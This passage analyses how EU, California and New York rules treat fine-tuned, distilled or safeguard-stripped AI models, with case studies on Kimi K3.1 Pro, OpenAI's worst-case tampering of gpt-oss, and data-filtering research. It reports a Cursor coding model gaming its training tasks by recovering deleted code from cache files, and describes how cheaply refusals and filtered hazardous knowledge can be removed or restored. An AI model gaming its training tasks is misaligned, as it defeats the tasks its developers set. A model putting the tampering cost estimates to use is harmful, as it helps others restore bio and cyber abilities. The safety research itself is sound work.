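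The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not seem to have changed either. In May 2026 the Commission's web page for them still offered the version of July 18, 2025, and there is no sign of a later one.

The Commission's enforcement powers over models began on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies in the EU. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, as Uuk notes, but both companies are original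 developers.

By early December, the Commission had not publicly treated any modifier as a provider. This is weak evidence about how it would handle a dangerous fine-tune. The Commission had predicted in 2025 that few modifications would reach the one-third threshold for now, and a company whose modification did reach it would be expected to report this itself.

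## California and New York: lines drawn by computing power and cost

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered modified models in more detail than the EU's AI Act does. It defined when a fine-tuned model became a new one and held the original developer responsible for most smaller changes. Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. California's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act kept the bill's main compute threshold but contain very little about models modified by someone other than the original developer.

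### Covered models and their derivatives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when the training began. The bill required the developer to write a safety protocol, test the model, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents. It prohibited the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

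Someone who fine-tuned a covered model created a new covered model by using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. The modifier then became a developer with the same duties. Below either figure, the modifier had none. The bill used the term "covered model derivative" for four things:

- "An unmodified copy of a covered model"
- a copy "subjected to post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning"
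- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million
- "A copy of a covered model that has been combined with other software"

The list includes unmodified copies to close a loophole in an earlier draft, which exempted derivatives from most of the rules. Under that draft, a developer could have copied its own model onto different hardware and claimed the exemption (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). The last item on the list would have covered most scaffolding.

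The original developer remained responsible for derivatives. It had to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing critical harm, test whether they might, and describe how its tests dealt with later modifications. It could not release a model if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk. The bill applied the same idea as California's rule for convertible pistols, but much more broadly, because it did not name a particular design flaw or method of conversion. The duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies that the developer controlled.

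The third item on the list appears to contain a drafting error. It covers only fine-tunes that cost more than $10 million, so under a literal reading, removing a model's refusals with a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning would not produce a derivative. Removing them by editing the weights directly, without new training data, would produce one under the second item, whatever the cost. The sponsors evidently did not intend this, because their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. A court might have found a way around the problem. The developer's tests had to address all post-training modifications, regardless of cost, and the bill's examples of these included removing safeguards.

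### How the line for fine-tuning moved

The first drafts of SB 1047 set no limit on how much a model could be fine-tuned and still count as a derivative. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary that favoured a strong bill, points out that a company releasing open weights might have been liable for unrelated models that others trained on top of its own. The version of June 5, 2024 fixed this by no longer treating a fine-tuned model as a derivative once the modifier had used more than 25 percent of the original compute. The European Commission adopted a similar test a year later with its one-third rule.

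Two weeks later the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The two tests give similar results for a model just over the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but the fixed figure is only 3 percent of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. A modifier can also apply a fixed figure without knowing exactly how much compute the original developer used.

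The committee's staff doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's own statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those numbers, a modifier could use about 20 million times as much data as it takes to change the model's behaviour before becoming responsible for the model. The committee responded by letting a state agency revise the compute thresholds from 2027, as evidence accumulated about the minimum fine-tuning needed to make a safe model unsafe.

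The $10 million minimum came in August. Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as further protection for open-source developers. No agency could change the minimum, so a small modifier could be sure of never having duties. But this undid much of what the committee had wanted. The agency could not have transferred responsibility to someone whose $1,000 fine-tune turned out to make a model dangerous.

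The August amendments also clarified that modifiers had to count only their own compute, because they might not know how much fine-tuning an open model had already received. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop people from coordinating their runs to evade the rule. Unconnected companies that retrained a model one after another would still have stayed under the threshold, as they can in the EU.

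### What the cost test did

An early version of the bill included a functional test, which covered a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if the developer could expect it to perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, dropped this test and added the $100 million one, so that coverage depended entirely on numerical thresholds.

The cost test made coverage depend on the rental price of chips. Training the example model takes about 57 million chip-hours at the speed the European Commission assumes for an H100. That costs $114 million at $2 an hour but about $86 million at $1.50, so the model would have been exempt at the lower price. The fine-tuning threshold applied only to covered models, so a company that retrained the exempt model on 12 trillion tokens would not have crossed it.

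People on opposite sides of the debate disliked this test for much the same reason. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024), which opposed the bill, objected that the first company to train above the threshold would be regulated permanently, while a competitor could train a model six months later and escape because compute had become cheaper. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* argued that the law would cover less and less as prices fell. A dollar figure does reassure start-ups that could not spend $100 million on a model, as the sponsors intended, but chip prices have no connection to what a model can do.

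### The dispute over open models

Opponents focused on developers' duty for derivative models. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), all supporters of open AI development, wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital industry's trade association, argued that no developer could certify that a model would remain free of hazards if someone removed all its protections. AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* made a similar point about an earlier draft, noting that fine-tuning can add almost anything to a model. A letter from House Science Committee Democrats predicted that developers would stop releasing open models in response, although smaller companies depend on them.

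The sponsors responded partly by amending the bill in August. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, which does not require a guarantee. Calvin also explained that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the person who caused the harm. If that person could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the developer would not be liable. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

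These limits resolve the ransom-note example, since a word processor contributes almost nothing to the crime. They offer much less protection to a developer whose open-weight model could help someone make a pathogen once its refusals were removed. The bill did not specify whether releasing such a model could ever count as reasonable care, given how easily outsiders remove refusals, and developers had good reason to worry that a court would rule that it could not. The bill's supporters could fairly have replied that such a model should not be released, but they would then have had to admit that the bill could in effect prohibit some open releases.

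Creating a derivative of a covered model did not make the modifier a developer, contrary to the claim by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP applied only to people who fine-tuned a covered model. The firm counted at least three existing models above that threshold, but their developers had trained them from scratch. The firm was right that fine-tuning had no minimum cost at the time, though the sponsors added a minimum two weeks later.

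### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener also wrote SB 53. He calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It sets no cost threshold for the model. Before releasing one, a "frontier developer" must publish a short transparency report that covers, for example, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic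 risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original Act had a $100 million cost test and also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment removed both provisions. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines frontier models and frontier developers almost exactly as California does and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

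### Whose computing power counts

Both laws add the compute from the original training run to the compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning therefore can't avoid the threshold by counting the two runs separately.

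The result is less clear if a second company does the additional training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* treats the threshold as cumulative, which would make the finished model, at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, a frontier model. But that alone does not make either company a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Under the most natural reading, each person counts only the compute they used themselves. The first company used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the second 2 × 10^25, so neither would be a frontier developer, even though the finished model would be a frontier model.

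A state attorney general could argue for a broader reading, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, and these include the rule for adding up compute. If a court therefore counted the original training run toward a modifier's compute, the second company would be a frontier developer. But so would the hospital, after about 170 chip-hours of fine-tuning the example model, because that model was already over the threshold. A court would probably reject this reading, since California's legislature declared that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

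On the narrower reading, someone who modifies the example model becomes a frontier developer only after training it on more than 33 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the original developer used. Few companies would spend that much on someone else's model when they could train their own for the same price. The corresponding thresholds are 10 trillion tokens under SB 1047 and about 11.3 trillion under the EU's guidelines.

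A company that is already a frontier developer because of its own model may be an exception. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and neither law requires the existing model to be the developer's own. A large laboratory that heavily modified a rival's open-weight model might therefore have to publish a report, while a start-up that made the same changes would not.

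Neither law now mentions distillation. Training the 30-billion-parameter model distilled from the example takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the threshold. New York's original wording would not have covered the model either, because training it takes roughly 100,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $200,000 at $2 an hour, far below the $5 million minimum. Neither law specifies how to count a merged model, but merging two models uses almost no compute, so someone who does it is unlikely to be a frontier developer.

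The table shows how each law would treat changes to the example model, assuming the model cost enough for SB 1047 to cover it and the modifier has no frontier model of its own.

| Change | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune on 100 million tokens | No duties for the modifier | No duties for the modifier |
| Removal of safeguards by a small fine-tune | No duties for the modifier, but the original developer had to test for it | No duties for the modifier |
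| Retraining on 12 trillion tokens | New covered model, and the modifier becomes its developer | Probably no duties for the modifier |
| Scaffolding | Derivative, for which the original developer answers | No duties for the modifier |
| Distilling into a model with 30 billion parameters | Not covered | Not covered |

### What remains of the duty for derivatives

Neither law requires the original developer to take reasonable care over derivatives or forbids it from releasing a dangerous model. Large frontier developers probably still have a weaker duty under the framework for catastrophic risk. Both laws define "deploy" to include making a model available for modification, so a developer of open weights would find it hard to defend a framework that ignored the removal of safeguards. But the developer chooses its own risk thresholds and precautions, so it could comply by publishing an honest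 account of fairly weak ones.

The developer also decides when its model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer determines that a modification is substantial, and the state can penalise the company for not following that framework. This allows flexibility for routine updates, but it gives the public little protection if a company sets the threshold too high, and it does not apply to outsiders who modify the model.

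The rules on reporting incidents fit open weights poorly. One kind of reportable incident is an "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. If an open-weight model's licence lets people modify it, removing the safeguards is not an unauthorised modification. The original developer would still have to report a catastrophe that its model materially helped to cause, but only after discovering it. Developers cannot see what most people do with downloaded weights.

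### Enforcement and federal law

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of SB 53's transparency and reporting rules, of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report but would face no fine under that clause for failing to. Even if a court adopted the broad reading of "frontier developer", the hospital or a small start-up would face little risk of a penalty. The same limit also weakens the law against a small company that knowingly sells a frontier model without safeguards.

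New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general must sue to impose them, and private individuals cannot sue under the Act. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will keep a register of large frontier developers and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The clause on those fines applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act does not define. It probably does not cover a hospital running the example model, although read alone it might seem to, because only large frontier developers have to register. The office can write regulations, which would be a good opportunity to settle this and to clarify whose compute counts.

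California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but it cannot make the changes itself. It must consider whether people can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

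SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order does not by itself invalidate a state law. By early December 2026 there was no sign that Congress or a court had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Both laws also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if a state agency decides that the federal one is at least as strict. That would replace the reporting rules but not the definitions of a frontier model and its developer.

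## Kimi K3.1 Pro and gpt-oss: what removing safeguards changes

The compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York would not normally cover somewho only removes a model's safeguards. Whether the law should treat the result as a new system depends partly on how the safeguard worked. Some safeguards stop a model from using a dangerous ability it has, while others keep it from gaining the ability. OpenAI studied this difference before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 by finding out how dangerous a hostile modifier could make the model. With Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot instead left hacking material out of part of the training.

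### Trained refusals and missing knowledge

Training a model to refuse questions about making pathogens leaves any information about pathogens in its weights. Modifiers can cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the model then gives help it was already capable of giving.

A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data. The model can then provide little dangerous information even if it never refuses, and a modifier who wants to add that capability has to find suitable data and train the model on it.

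Unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget something, is harder to classify. It is meant to remove knowledge, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) groups it with refusal training because hostile fine-tuning can quickly restore the lost ability. A law that distinguished safeguards that remove knowledge from those that only suppress its use would therefore have to classify them by test results, not by what developers call their methods.

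There is a good reason for the law to distinguish removing refusals from adding knowledge the model lacked. A developer that relies on refusals has released the ability and could have measured it. When the knowledge was missing, the modifier has added something that the developer deliberately left out and may never have been able to test.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. During the later stages of training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier's commentary on the company's launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between the main training run and the final tuning, and to a set of security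 tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

The company then compared that version with one trained without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and a model solves a task if it can make the program run code it supplies. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, and a rival open model from DeepSeek had solved 85.7 percent, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

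Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one Kimi model to the next. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model fails twice as many tasks as the version without the cuts, but it is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Developers rarely publish such comparisons, and this one is useful because the two versions differ mainly in their security data. It does not show what thorough filtering could achieve, because Moonshot removed material only from the later training stages and started with a base model that had presumably already learned a good deal about security. Hacking may also be hard to filter out because much of it depends on general skill at reading and writing code, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

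The comparison also doesn't show whether the reduction would last if someone retrained the model on the missing material, because Moonshot tested the model only as released. A modifier who reversed the cuts would presumably end up with something close to the 90.5 percent version.

Governments have tested both Kimi models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the older model, Kimi K3, which scored 32 percent on a public test called ExploitBench. NIST found that this put K3 ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. Moonshot's 33.3 percent is close to K3's score but comes from a different test.

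The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI also noted a lack of refusals from Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone using it for hacking may have no refusals to remove.

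Moonshot justifies the release by saying that it does not want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that its model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review. AISI's result roughly supports the claim about timing, since the weights Moonshot published in November matched a model from June.

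But a standard based on the best closed models loosens whenever those models improve. It also doesn't account for how much less control a developer has over published weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) note that developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are little help in judging what a determined person could do by modifying the weights. The team therefore took a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, and tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

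They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. At $2 per chip-hour, that budget would pay for between about 1 and 9 percent of the compute used to train the example model from the first section, which is below the EU's one-third threshold.

One modified version almost never refused and kept its general abilities. The team also trained the model further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking contests. OpenAI did not release any of these versions. The team compared them with three Chinese open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3, which it used in biology with refusals switched off.

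| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the hostile training | Large gains on many tests | Slight gain on professional-level contest problems, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one in-house test and worse on the others, about equal on outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the best, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on outside tests | Not compared |
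| Compared with human experts | Better at some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No experts tested |
| Simulated networks | Not applicable | 0 percent for every model unless it had hints |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach that level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. OpenAI considered both findings when it decided to release the model.

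The biology results show that a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. On one set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20 percent. The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version did better than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to ending the refusals and to the browser, though some came from new skill. In hacking, the released gpt-oss had not refused any of the test tasks, and the extra training improved its results very little.

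OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of hazardous biology by filtering the training data and roughly halving the amount it used from several biology datasets. To check the effect, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that halving. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. A law that gives developers credit for filtering should therefore require evidence that the filtering reduced the model's ability in the dangerous subject.

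The study has several weaknesses, most of which the team acknowledged. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try putting the filtered documents back. It also did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so it probably overestimated gpt-oss's lead over them. OpenAI was evaluating its own product while deciding whether to release it. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add only a little risk but together bring open models to a dangerous level.

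The findings also became outdated quickly. In August 2025, none of the models could get through even the easy simulated networks without hints. By December 2026, an open-weight model was performing about as well on AISI's networks as a leading closed model from June. A worst-case test before release is the best evidence available about an open model, but it shows only what testers could achieve with the methods and tools they had that month.

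### How long missing knowledge stays missing

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that the effects of filtering training data can survive tampering. The researchers trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. For some versions, they first searched the data for terms associated with biological threats. The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, between 8 and 10 percent of the total. A weaker filter used a second program to return harmless documents to the data for the final part of training. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1 percent.

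The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about hazardous biology, and about as well on everything else. The questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences that developers add after training did.

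Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those later defences. The hospital from earlier sections could therefore fine-tune a filtered model on clinical notes with less risk of accidentally weakening a safeguard.

Filtering does not stop a model from using a textbook or search results that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing when a forbidden subject comes up, helped with this. But no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained the model and supplied the text. They add that a model may offer limited extra help in such cases, since a person with the same search tool could read the material directly.

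Maiwald and colleagues estimated in 2026 that the computing needed to undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, if the modifier had suitable data and knew how to fine-tune a model. This suggests that Casper's claim in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", was too strong.

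In their own experiments, they left viral proteins out of the training data for protein models of up to 3 billion parameters. Protein models are specialised biology models that developers usually release with open weights. Leaving out the data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Further training on the missing data restored the performance and cost about $80 for the largest model.

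Other researchers are trying to make the missing knowledge harder to add. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which loses less harmless text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject. Once every 50 training steps, they used some of the removed documents to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting that text.

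A model with about 1 billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage was about twentyfold at that size but only threefold in the smallest model, so the method may work even better on larger models, though nobody has yet shown this.

All these amounts are tiny compared with the original training:

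| Study | Largest model | Later training | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Withstood up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | Undone by at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.4% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion parameters | Undone by 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with their added defence | 1 billion parameters | Undone by 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% |

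Each team measured recovery differently, so the rows are not a ranking. For example, Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a small model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a larger one could answer specialist questions. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of attack in an attempt at a common standard.

If the example model needed the same share of its original training as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, adding the missing knowledge would cost roughly $60,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That price would deter most individuals but few companies. Reaching the EU's one-third threshold would cost about $38 million. The estimate is very rough, partly because Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grows with model size, while an earlier study of text models did not. But it suggests that a compute threshold would miss someone who adds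 a dangerous ability almost as surely as someone who only removes refusals.

### Does removing a safeguard create a new system?

People who think removing safeguards creates a new system can argue that most people who download a model will never alter it, so refusals are a real obstacle for them, and someone who publishes a copy without safeguards removes that obstacle for everybody. A functional test would show a huge change in the model's behaviour, such as the jump from about zero to above expert level on OpenAI's biology questions. The original developer's safety report would also describe a product that behaves quite differently from the one people are now using.

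The opposite view is that the original developer released the ability and the modifier only uncovered it. OpenAI's results support this, since the extra training itself added little. Treating a model with its safeguards removed as a new system could also reward developers for weak safeguards. A developer could claim only the original model as its product and leave an anonymous modifier responsible for the rest, which would happen sooner if the safeguards were easier to remove. The new duties would also achieve little, because a modifier would have to repeat tests that the developer should have done before release, and the tenth copy without safeguards adds hardly any danger to the first.

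For trained refusals, the second view is more convincing. The developer should test the model with its refusals removed and be held responsible for what it finds, because only the developer can act before the weights are public. A law can still prohibit modifiers from knowingly publishing or selling a version that helps people make biological weapons, without declaring that version a new model. California similarly restricts sales of convertible pistols and separately punishes people who convert them.

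Adding missing knowledge is different from removing safeguards. If the developer really kept a dangerous ability out of the model and a modifier adds it, the modified model can do something the original could not, even if the training cost little. It makes sense to treat the modified model as a new system and the modifier as its developer.

Regulators could use the developer's worst-case test as the dividing line. A modified model would count as new only if it went clearly beyond the most dangerous version the developer had managed to produce. A copy of gpt-oss that simply stopped refusing would not qualify, but one trained to reach OpenAI's "High" level in biology would. Restoring the hacking data to Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a borderline case. It might add about 9.5 points to an already strong ability, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was enough.

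This approach would give developers a reason to test badly. A developer that made little effort would report a mild worst case, and more later modifications would then seem to go beyond it. The law would have to set a minimum budget and level of skill for the test, and judge modifications against what a competent tester would have found. OpenAI could manage that but a university releasing a small model could not, so the requirement should apply only to models near a dangerous level of ability.

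Even with good testing, it would sometimes be unclear whether a modification added an ability or uncovered one the model already had. Further training often does both at once, as it did in OpenAI's biology experiment. In 2028, a modifier with better methods may get dangerous help from weights released in 2025, even if no tester could have gotten that help in 2025. It would then be hard to tell whether the ability was there all along.

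## Coding agents built on open weights: heavy retraining and scaffolding

Stripping a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The American company Cursor used far more to build Composer 2, a coding model it released in March 2026. It retrained another developer's open weights with about three times as much compute as their original training had taken.

### How much of Composer 2 is Cursor's own work

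Cursor makes a program in which AI agents write and edit software. It presented Composer 2 as an in-house model, but on launch day a user on X posted a screenshot showing that the base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed this and wrote that the base accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model, according to techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of pretraining, not of all compute. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) and said Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 under a commercial partnership.

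Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of further training on the base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor first trained the model on a large dataset, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on its attempts at programming tasks. Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same Kimi weights and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, attributes 85 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5 to Cursor.

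The EU's one-third rule compares the new compute with the original compute, not with the total. If a modifier accounts for a share *s* of the finished model's compute, then:

modification compute ÷ original compute = s ÷ (1 − s)

A modifier reaches the one-third line when *s* is 25 percent. For Composer 2, *s* is about 75 percent, so the ratio is about 3, or nine times the line. For Composer 2.5, the ratio is about 5.7, or 17 times the line. Fine-tuning the example model on 100 million tokens to remove its refusals gives a ratio of 0.000003, about a millionth of Composer 2's.

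Both shares come from Cursor, which has a commercial reason to stress its own contribution. But even if its ratio for Composer 2 were nine times too high, the company would still be at the threshold. It is also unclear how a regulator would count reinforcement learning, which uses much of its compute to generate attempts at tasks. The European Commission would presumably include that compute, because it counts compute used to generate non-public training data.

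### What the compute rules make of it

If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it has probably become the provider of a new general-purpose model. According to the technical report, Composer 2 can also answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs, which weakens the argument that a coding model is too specialised to count as general-purpose. Selling the model only inside Cursor's own product would not change this, because one of the AI Act's recitals treats a model as being on the market when its provider builds it into a system that is on the market.

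Whether Cursor has the heavier duties for systemic risk depends on how much compute Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Composer 2's total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used more than 2.5 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so training it on about 13 trillion tokens would use that much, and one small model in the Commission's annex was trained on 36 trillion. Cursor could therefore have safety-testing duties for Composer 2 that Moonshot never had for Kimi K2.5.

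The laws in California and New York almost certainly do not apply, because Cursor's own training would reach 10^26 FLOP only if Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on about 174 trillion tokens.

Cursor is moving away from other companies' weights. In its May post, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported the first joint model in July. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and the product is now called Grok Build, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026). Cursor and its owner are the original developer of a model they train from scratch.

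### Is Composer really a different model?

The test results suggest that it is, at least for programming. On CursorBench, the company's in-house test of tasks from its engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 percent and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7.

The gain is less certain on SWE-bench Multilingual, where models fix reported bugs in several programming languages. Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 percent when Cursor ran it in Cursor's own software. But Moonshot had reported 73.0 percent for Kimi K2.5, which would reduce the gain to 0.7 percentage points. Cursor trained Composer 2 inside the software that customers use, so some of the model's advantage may come from a better fit with that software.

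Retraining also produced behaviour that Moonshot could not have tested for. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. The model sometimes searched for traces of the removed features instead. In one case it found an old cache file, worked out the format and recovered the description of a deleted function. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools. The behaviour was fairly harmless, but it supports the Commission's view that companies that heavily modify a model should do their own testing.

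More programming skill may also mean more hacking skill, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so there is a reasonable case for requiring Cursor to test its model. Oddly, the one-third rule covers a coding assistant but not a copy of Kimi K2.5 with its refusals removed, which might be more dangerous.

According to its product page, Cursor also learns from customers' use and releases improved versions several times a day. The Commission's guidelines treat these releases as updates to Cursor's own model, which avoids the unworkable result of counting each one as a new model.

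### How much scaffolding adds

Scaffolding, which programmers often call a harness, can greatly improve a model's performance without any further training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is an early survey of such gains and converts them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with an enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with compute C′, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

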